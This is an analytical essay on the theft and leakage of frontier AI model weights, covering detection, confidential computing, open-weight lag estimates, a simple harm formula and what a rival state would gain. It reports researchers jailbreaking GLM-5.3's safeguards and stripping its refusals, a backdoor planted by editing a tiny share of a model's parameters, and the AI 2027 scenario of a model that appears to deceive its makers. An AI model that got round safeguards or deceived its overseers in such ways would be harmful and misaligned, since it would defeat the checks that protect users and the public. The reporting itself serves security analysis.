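**Early detection.** Detecting a theft is most useful while the copying is under way, because the developer's staff can then cut the connection. Afterwards, the developer can only warn others what to expect. Wasil and colleagues observe that a theft is easier to detect once it has happened, when the knowledge is less useful. They recommend looking instead for evidence that someone intends to steal a model, for example by intercepting communications in which foreign officials discuss a model they shouldn't know about.

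Companies could also plan their response better. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The group ranked shared plans for responding to security incidents third in cost-effectiveness among all the improvements it considered.

A stolen model can also be hard to recognise after someone has retrained and renamed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tools for tracing the origin of harmful models in its list of research still needed.

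**Removal from hosting sites.** Meta's experience shows that large sites will cooperate with a copyright owner, but they are less strict about models that nobody has asked them to remove. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has stripped out the refusals (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The company later removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up.

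A stolen frontier model would get more attention than these, and a large host would probably delete it within hours. It would then circulate by torrent, and anyone who downloaded it would risk getting a copy that had been tampered with. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02 percent of its parameters, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A developer that publishes a model can sign the file so that users can check for tampering, but nobody vouches for a leaked copy. This risk should put off careful companies, though not necessarily criminals.

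A government could try to deny computing power to people who use a leaked model by requiring cloud companies to check their customers and refuse anyone who runs it. This would have done almost nothing about LLaMA, which people ran at home. It is more promising for today's frontier models because they are much larger. Even Mistral Large 4 needs about a terabyte of memory at full size, so most people who wanted to use a model like that would have to rent a server.

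Cloud companies generally don't inspect what their customers compute, and many customers pay for that privacy. Compressing a model also reduces the hardware needed to run it, and a group could rent hardware from a company in a country without the rule. So the measure would probably reduce the number of people who use a leaked model and slow down the rest, but not stop a determined group.

Confidential computing keeps a model's weights encrypted in storage. A chip proves to a key server that it is genuine and running approved software. The server then releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside a sealed area that even the machine's administrator can't read. A thief who copies the stored file gets only scrambled data.

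Chips that support confidential computing are already on the market. But the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked putting it into practice as the fourth most important task ahead, which suggests that protection is far from complete. They ranked developing a tamper-proof hardware module for guarding weights eighth. These measures prevent a usable leak but do nothing about one that has already happened. Confidential computing could even help a thief, since it would stop a cloud company from seeing that a customer was running a stolen model.

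**Models tied to particular hardware.** Researchers have also explored models that would work only on restricted chips. For example, a chip could contain a secret that alters its calculations, and the model could be trained to expect the alteration. The weights would then produce nonsense on an ordinary chip, though a thief with enough data and computing power might be able to retrain the model to work on one.

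MIRI also describes "self-destructing" models, which developers would train to be very difficult to fine-tune for specified tasks. This could keep someone from adding a dangerous ability to a harmless model, but it wouldn't help with a model such as Mythos 5, which already has dangerous abilities.

None of these measures can take a working copy away from a state that keeps it secret. The state has no reason to upload the file, so no hosting site can remove it. It doesn't need to rent servers from a company that might ask questions. If it never reveals that it has the weights, the victim may not know about the leak. Chip export controls can limit how many copies it runs at once, but a few servers would be enough for its most valuable work. Another government that knew where those servers were and was willing to risk retaliation could try to destroy them by sabotage or a cyberattack, but the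 state could still have a backup stored elsewhere.

### Repairing the damage

Much of the damage from hacking can be repaired. If criminals use a leaked model to find a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can fix it and send the fix to every user. If they steal a company's keys or passwords, the company can replace them, and if they encrypt its files for ransom, it can restore them from backups. These repairs cost money and come too late for anyone who has already lost something, but they stop the same attack from working again.

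Other damage is permanent. If a leaked model helps someone cause an epidemic, vaccines may eventually end it, but they can't bring back the people it killed. An engineered pathogen copies itself as it spreads, so it could be as hard to recall as the weights. A government can change its codes after a rival reads its secret plans, but the rival still knows the plans. It would also still know the contents of any old messages that a model helped it decrypt. A country that loses a military lead can try to build a new one, though it will have lost whatever the old one would have let it do in the meantime.

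A public leak gives more people the chance to do harm, but a private theft may do damage that is harder to repair. After a public leak, defenders know which model the attackers have. They can run it on their own software and prioritize the flaws it finds. A state with a secret copy would probably use it for spying and weapons research, where most of the damage is permanent. Its targets wouldn't know what to look for. If the state found a flaw in a widely used program, it could exploit the flaw sparingly for years without disclosing it.

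### Adapting while a capability is scarce

Defenders can also prepare before a capability becomes common. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who has advanced models will become less feasible as more developers learn to build them, and that control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It calls on governments to also reduce the harm that a capability does once it has spread.

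"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For an attack on a power grid, this could mean deterring attackers with the threat of arrest, securing the grid's control systems, and giving hospitals backup generators. The generators would be useful however the attackers obtained their model, and even if they used no AI.

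Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that the first developer to reach a new AI capability spends a great deal on it, but the cost then falls quickly and many others can soon reach it too. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", when only a few companies have the capability but everyone can see that it will spread. Software companies can use that time to fix flaws, and governments can use it to strengthen defences against disease.

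A leak shortens the buffer. Suppose that a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, and that open-weight models will match it in ten months. If the weights leak publicly after two months, defenders lose eight of the ten months they were counting on. After a private theft, few people still have the capability, but the thief is one of them. Toner's argument therefore also supports guarding weights well, at least while the buffer lasts.

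A public leak would give defenders the model, but attackers would get it at the same time, so defenders would lose any head start. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers, CBS News reports. That is a good reason to give defenders access, but access doesn't require a leak. Anthropic already provides Mythos 5 to invited organisations, which can search their systems for flaws before attackers have anything similar.

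A more serious objection to relying on adaptation is that defenders may adapt too slowly to prevent misuse. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. One of them exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. In May, criminals built the tool into WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and locked people's files. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, largely because their owners hadn't installed the fix. NHS England estimated that the attack led English hospitals and surgeries to cancel more than 19,000 appointments.

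The defenders in that case had a free fix available two months before the attack. Adapting to a leaked frontier model could be harder because the model might find many flaws at once, in hospital equipment and factory machines as well as in Windows, and some of those machines are hard to update. But AI can also help write and test fixes, so the delay may be shorter today than it was in 2017.

Biological defences take longer still. A country may need years to build vaccine factories or improve the ventilation of its buildings. Özcan and colleagues also suggest that people might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after its release and misuse, in which case nobody would have known to start preparing. Adaptation therefore seems a reasonable answer to many cyber harms if the buffer is long enough, but a much weaker answer to an engineered pandemic.

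### The Soviet bomb

Atomic espionage is the usual comparison for an irreversible leak. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The United States could not take that knowledge back, and on 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

Historians differ on how much sooner that test happened because of the spies. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. That implies the spies saved it about two or three years, while other historians put it at a year or two. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.

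These figures depend on guesses about what would have happened without the leak, but there are good reasons to think the time saved was limited. Soviet physicists were also working on their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the American one, and they tested it successfully in 1951. The programme was also short of uranium, which Fuchs's description couldn't supply. The disclosure was permanent, but its main effect was to bring the Soviet bomb forward by a few years.

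A theft of weights might follow the same pattern, since a rival with capable developers would eventually build a similar model itself. But Fuchs passed on instructions, and the Soviet Union still had to build the reactors and factories. In that respect, his information was closer to an AI company's algorithmic insights than to its weights. Someone who stole weights would save all the time they would have needed to train such a model.

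AI also advances much more in two years than nuclear weapons did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. Stealing the newest model would probably save a capable rival months rather than years.

Even a short head start can have lasting consequences if a government acts on it. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in early 1950, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test. Some historians think the bomb made him more willing to risk it. If they are right, the spies who sped up the Soviet bomb by perhaps two years helped cause a war that killed millions of people.

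## How the harm depends on capability and on time

The marginal harm of a weight leak is the harm beyond what the same people could have done with models they already had. If a fraudster uses a stolen model to write messages he could have written equally well with a free one, the victims still lose their money, but the leak has caused no additional harm. For most people, the alternative to a stolen model is the best open-weight model they can run. For a state with its own AI industry, it may be an unpublished model from one of its own companies.

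The marginal harm of a leak usually falls over time, because the stolen weights stay the same while the alternatives improve. Even an irreversible leak may stop mattering once anyone can download a better model, as had largely happened with LLaMA by the time Meta published Llama 2.

### A simple model

Simple algebra can only illustrate how capability and time combine, because nobody has measured how much harm a given lead in capability causes.

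Suppose a stolen model leads the best alternative its holder could use by G points on some scale of capability, and the alternatives improve by g points a year. After t years the lead has shrunk to G − gt, and it disappears after G/g years. Suppose also that each point of lead lets the holder do k units of extra harm a year. On a graph, the yearly harm starts at kG and falls in a straight line to zero, so the total is the area of a triangle:

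H = ½ × (G/g) × kG = kG²/(2g)

The examples here measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates from the results of many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scored just over 159, a rise of about 13 points a year. Over a longer period the rise has been about 14 points a year, and the examples assume that free models improve at that rate too.

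A 4-month lead is then 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7 points, and the total harm is 4.7²k/28, or about 0.78k. A 12-month lead is 14 points, and the total harm is 14²k/28, or 7k. Tripling the lead multiplies the harm by nine, because the holder has a bigger advantage and longer to use it.

Whoever holds the leaked weights does three quarters of the harm in the first half of the model's lead. If a government needs two months to respond to the leak of a model with a four-month lead, even a perfect response can prevent only the last quarter of the harm.

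The formula also gives a lower harm for a leak when free models improve faster. This is correct for the harm caused by the leak, but victims may still suffer the same attacks from people using free models.

### Thresholds and irreparable events

Some kinds of harm may require a minimum level of capability. For example, a model that can almost build a working exploit is of little use to a criminal who can't finish it. A leak causes such harm only if the model has reached that level, and it stops adding to the harm once freely available models reach it too.

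Suppose the threshold is 6 points above the best free model on the day of the theft. A stolen model with a 5-point lead does none of this harm. A model with an 8-point lead does harm until free models reach the threshold, which takes about five months if they gain 14 points a year. A model with a 12-point lead does harm for the same five months, because anything above the threshold is enough. If free models have already passed the threshold, the marginal harm is zero however good the stolen model is.

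For events such as engineered epidemics, people may care more about whether one happens at all than about the total harm. If a leak causes additional events of this kind at a constant average rate of λ a year for T years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λT). The rates in the table are assumptions.

| Rate added by the leak | Chance over 4 months | Chance over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| One event per 100 years (λ = 0.01) | 0.3% | 1.0% |
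| One event per 10 years (λ = 0.1) | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| One event per 2 years (λ = 0.5) | 15% | 39% |

When the chances are small, tripling the lead roughly triples the risk. If the rate also rises in proportion to the lead, as in the first model, the risk rises about ninefold. Nobody has a sound estimate of λ for any real model. But even the lowest figure in the table is worrying if the event is bad enough, since a 0.33 percent chance of a million deaths means about 3,300 deaths on average.

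### How far behind open-weight models are

How far a stolen frontier model is ahead of free ones depends on the open-weight lag, the time the best open-weight model takes to match the best closed one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the lag had averaged four months and the gap 8 points, compared with its earlier estimates of three months and about 7 points.

The four-month lag and the 8-point gap compare the open model with different closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the time since any closed model first reached the open model's score. The gap in points compares the open model with the best closed model available now, which may have just jumped ahead. This is why the gap is larger than the 4.7 points that four months would imply at 14 points a year.

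In Epoch's table, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored nearly 8 points higher. Someone who stole GPT-5.5 Pro that week would have had a lead of almost seven months at the assumed pace. The formula gives about 2.3k for an 8-point lead, three times the figure for a 4-month lead. For a leak of the newest model, the gap in points is probably the better place to start, though the margins of error on these scores overlap.

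The true lag may also be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap when they run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. If the lag were twice as long, the formula would give four times the harm.

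The lag between closed and open models has varied a good deal. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. But DeepSeek published a capable reasoning model only four months after OpenAI introduced the first.

For national security, the lag in hacking ability matters more than the lag in general ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the hacking lag in the summer of 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI had released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older.

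AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks, and the networks have no defenders. Overall, it estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

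The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that the model's general ability was level with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many attempts may therefore do nearly as well with a weaker open model as with a stolen one, at least on jobs where a failed attempt does not harm the attacker.

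### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August and partly repeated that jump.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Anthropic tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude from these tests that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building exploits from start to finish without human help.

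*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 randomly selected tasks from a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, never did.

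Anthropic also had researchers work with the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned public information about two known flaws into a working exploit. That took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

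GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent such use. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals, and it kept most of its other abilities.

Anthropic ran these tests in isolated environments, so they don't show how the model would do against a company that notices an intruder. Anthropic also competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that its own way of releasing models is safer. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier and ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

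Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is further behind on long attacks than on single exploits. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages, and it completed three at least once, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests. When Irregular examined successful runs in which GLM-5.3 had looked for flaws in open-source code, it found that memorised code had contributed to about 80 percent of them. The model may therefore do worse on private software that it has never seen.

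In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of hacking ability. Anthropic's comparison covers a narrower skill and implies a gap of about four months, the time from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3. Either way, someone who stole the best closed model in the autumn of 2026 would have gained a real but temporary advantage.

### Stealing a model before its release

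Estimates of the lag start from the day a closed model is released, but developers have the weights earlier. They test a finished model, add safeguards to it and may use it internally for months. A thief who steals the weights during that time gets a longer lead.

Suppose free models would match a new model four months after its release, and someone steals it three months before release. The lead is then seven months instead of four, which is less than twice as long, but the harm given by the formula roughly triples, from 0.78k to about 2.4k.

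The theft of an unreleased model may be worse than this calculation suggests. Other developers can't distil a model they can't query, so the alternatives may take longer to catch up. Defenders can't test their systems against it either, unless its developer gives them early access. If someone had leaked Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, attackers would have had it before most of those 10,000 vulnerabilities had been found.

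### Falling costs

The alternatives improve partly because training gets cheaper, as chips deliver more computing for the money and better methods need less computing. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), describe two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model to a given level of capability. The performance effect is that every actor gets a better model for the same money. This includes the leading developers, who tend to reach new capabilities first because they spend the most.

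Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has historically halved about every eight months. At that rate, a level that costs $100 million to reach today would cost $12.5 million in two years, which a much smaller company could afford. But a developer that still had $100 million to spend could then buy the equivalent of $800 million of training at today's efficiency.

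The access effect therefore makes any particular leak matter less over time, but the performance effect means there will usually be a newer model worth stealing. Protecting a frontier model for a year or two can be worthwhile even if everyone will eventually have something as good, and a developer has to protect each new model.

### Whether the lag will lengthen

The open-weight lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. In August 2026 Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights on safety grounds. At first it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. The delay was short, since Anthropic's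 researchers had altered the weights by late September.

Some companies have gone further and kept strong models closed altogether. Meta and Alibaba built their reputations partly on open models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from the spring of 2026, as available only through the developers' servers. Muse Spark scored 155.1. If Meta had released its weights in April, the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and the best open-weight model would have been about 4 points instead of nearly 8, and the formula's estimate of the harm from stealing GPT-5.5 Pro would have been about 70 percent lower.

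One company's decision to withhold a model has a limited effect on the lag, which depends on the best model that anyone publishes. If Zhipu had kept GLM-5.3 to itself, attackers could still have used Moonshot's Kimi K3, though it is noticeably weaker. CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32 percent on ExploitBench, while eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, from Zhipu's own tests. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek would all have to hold back their best models to lengthen the lag by much, and each has a commercial reason to publish if the others don't.

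If they did all hold back and the lag grew from four months to ten, the marginal harm of each leak would be about six times as large under the formula. Total harm could well fall, because fewer people would have the capability, so this isn't an argument for publishing dangerous models. But good security would become more valuable, including at the Chinese companies, whose unpublished models would then be worth stealing too.

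### What the formula leaves out

A holder that uses the stolen model to speed up its own research can keep a lead after free models catch up with the stolen one, and the formula leaves this out. If the model makes a company's AI researchers 20 percent more productive for six months, the company gains a little over a month of progress, which it keeps after the stolen model is out of date. The gain could be much larger if AI systems take over more of the research. This mainly concerns rival developers and states, because criminal groups do no such research.

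The harm from a given lead also depends on how well defenders have prepared, and they may need longer to prepare than the lead lasts. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic of open release replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. If the critic is right, free models may match the leaked one long before defenders are ready. The leak would then stop adding to the harm, but the attacks would continue.

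Benchmark points are also a poor measure of danger. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities. But Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent on ExploitBench, far above GLM-5.3, and completed 247 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test in which GLM-5.3 completed 130. An attacker who needs working exploits would therefore gain a great deal by stealing Mythos 5, even though the two models score about the same on CyberGym. A general index such as Epoch's can hide such differences because it averages over many skills unrelated to attacks.

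### The developers' danger thresholds

Developers try to identify the capabilities that matter most by defining thresholds in advance. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

| Area | High | Critical | First models that OpenAI treated as reaching a level |
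|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | High: GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026). Critical: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one | High: ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) |
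| AI research | Is worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | None announced by early October 2026 |

The entries for the High level are partly precautionary because OpenAI applied that level when it could not rule out that a model had the ability. The table also simplifies the definitions, some of which have alternative tests.

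Anthropic's two levels for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, are similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached only the lower one. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic told CyberScoop that without safeguards the model's hacking capabilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". This warning covers one model and doesn't set a threshold for others.

A leaked model above one of these thresholds may add little to the harm that free models already make possible. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is defined relative to the tools people had in 2021, so a free model may have passed it too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its PhD-level expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60 percent. Given how far open-weight models usually lag, some can probably answer such questions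 as well as those experts by now. A stolen model would add more harm if it could guide people through laboratory work that free models get wrong.

A leak would do the most harm if the model had crossed a capability threshold that no open-weight model was near. The gap in exploit building between the open-weight GLM-5.3 and the closed Mythos 5 suggests that the best closed models were still past such a threshold in hacking in the autumn of 2026.

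### Leaks of weaker models

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made an early and influential case for judging models by marginal risk. They argued that anyone claiming an open model helps criminals should compare it with closed models and older tools such as search engines, and account for existing defences. The available studies gave them too little evidence to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. They wrote about deliberate publication, but their reasoning also applies to leaks.

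By this standard, leaks of weaker models do little harm. A model that leaks a year after its release will usually be worse than several free ones. Even a fairly new model adds little if it only helps with tasks that free models already do well, such as writing phishing emails. The LLaMA and miqu leaks fit this argument, since nobody seems to have documented serious harm from either.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that people have overestimated the danger of open-weight models. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with hacking skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this warning with the joint AISI and CAISI tests of Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The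 best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of the work, so it was limited by a lack of skill.

That reassurance was out of date within about two months, when Anthropic's researchers watched GLM-5.3 build complete exploits on the same benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues' method is still sound, but its results now depend heavily on the date. A leaked model could be harmless in early 2024 because no model, free or stolen, was much use for serious attacks. In late 2026, an older leaked model may add little harm because free models are already dangerous.

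How much a thief gains from stolen weights can change within months. Someone who stole the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had about four months in which no freely downloadable model could build exploits nearly as well. A thief who took them in October would have gained much less, because by then anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had come within six exploits of Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test.

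## What a rival state would gain

The national security case for guarding weights depends on a chain of events. A rival state steals the weights of a leading American model and runs them on enough chips to make significant use of them. It then uses the model for spying, hacking, weapons design or its own AI research, and the United States loses a lead that would have affected the balance of power. If any step after the theft fails, the crime still costs the developer a lot of money, but the damage to national security is much smaller.

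Most writers on the subject have China in mind. Other governments could steal weights too, but only China has AI companies close behind the American ones.

### Three statements of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and would then make many years of progress in one year or less. He thought this would give the leading country a decisive military advantage, and that a rival that stole the systems' weights at that point could start the same process itself. Before that point, he considered algorithmic secrets the more important target, and he predicted that American companies would leak crucial ones to China within 12 to 24 months.

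That period ended in June 2026. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a leak, though a successful spy would be unlikely to reveal one. His complaint about weak security still applies, since OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly can't keep out a determined state. He also thought stolen secrets were the most likely way for China to stay competitive, but the evidence since then points more to rented chips and distillation.

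Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argued that governments should keep dangerous weights from terrorists, much as they guard material for nuclear weapons. They doubted that any great power could keep a monopoly on AI strong enough to dominate the others, because rivals would sabotage the project first, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing the data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, a rival could end another country's lead without stealing its weights.

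No government has publicly admitted to sabotaging another's AI project, so the theory remains largely untested. It also requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got, which is hard when the most important work happens inside private companies.

*AI 2027* (April 2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, contains the most detailed account of a theft. China's leaders first debate when to steal a model, since waiting would get them a better one but the company may have improved its security by then. In February 2027 their spies use an insider's credentials to copy a model called Agent-2 from 25 servers in under two hours. Its American developer has been using Agent-2 to triple the speed of its research on algorithms. China gets a smaller speedup because it has less computing power, but by the autumn it is only about two months behind. American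 officials then have to decide whether to stop using a newer model that appears to be deceiving its makers, and the main argument for continuing is that China is so close behind.

As of December 2026, the date of the fictional theft was still in the future. The scenario has the leading company working towards SL3 in early 2026 and still far from protection against states, which is close to what the Financial Times reported that December. Its estimate of China's computing power looks less accurate. It gives China about 12 percent of the world's supply for AI, which means the United States could have at most about seven times as much. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit best known for career advice, puts the ratio at roughly 16, though the two figures may count rented chips differently.

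### How far China trails

According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Across dozens of tests, 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months.

The race looks closer in Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart in performance, according to The Next Web (2026). That is compatible with a lag of several months, because even a small difference in scores can take a developer half a year to make up. The UK AI Security Institute's figure of four to seven months is for hacking, though NDTV reported it as if it covered AI in general.

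These lags measure the time since an American model first did as well as today's best Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts them with the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will need to match today's best American model. The forward-looking gap is the time a state would save by stealing that model's weights, but it is less certain because it is a forecast. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, found that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each new generation. A thief will save less time than the backward-looking figures suggest if Chinese companies keep up that pace, and more if the shortage of chips slows them down.

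### Chips for a stolen model

China has a severe shortage of AI computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much of it as China. The Netherlands and the United States block sales to China of the best chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and American rules restrict sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

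China makes up part of the difference with American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million NVIDIA graphics cards that fall just below the limits in the export rules. Other firms smuggle better chips. More often, they rent them abroad, which the rules allow. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

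A spy agency with stolen weights would probably keep the model on chips inside China rather than rent. It wouldn't need many. The optimistic estimate given earlier was that 475 servers running a model the size of Mistral Large 4 could produce 160 billion tokens a day. If the model needed 1,000 tokens to read and summarise an intercepted message, that would be enough for 160 million messages a day. A larger model would process fewer, but still far more than any staff of human analysts could.

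China's shortage of chips would therefore do little to stop it from using a stolen model for spying and hacking. The shortage would matter more for a company that wants to serve hundreds of millions of customers, and for research, which requires many experiments.

### Spying, hacking and weapons

China already has people who could put a better model to use. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes leaked technical documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries, and possibly for training AI to support them. Anthropic also found a Chinese-speaking group using Claude to look for software flaws, and identified two of the members as undergraduates in Hunan. The group discovered several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

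The Hunan group used Claude without stealing anything, so part of this ability is available to anyone who can open an account. But Anthropic could watch what the group did and publish a report on it, which it couldn't do if a ministry ran its own copy of the model.

It is harder to say how many more attacks would succeed. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. Reports of vulnerabilities then reached record levels, but by mid-September Martin could find no matching rise in attacks. State hackers may not yet have been using the flaws they had found, or defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

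A stolen model would probably help less with conventional weapons. Engineers could use it to write software or simulate designs, but the state would still have to build and test the weapons. A few months' advantage in AI rarely matters much to a missile programme that takes ten years.

### What China gets without stealing

Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that, based on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind the United States in AI. Its real lag is about half that. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, attributes the difference largely to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. It thinks distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips. Anthropic claims that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

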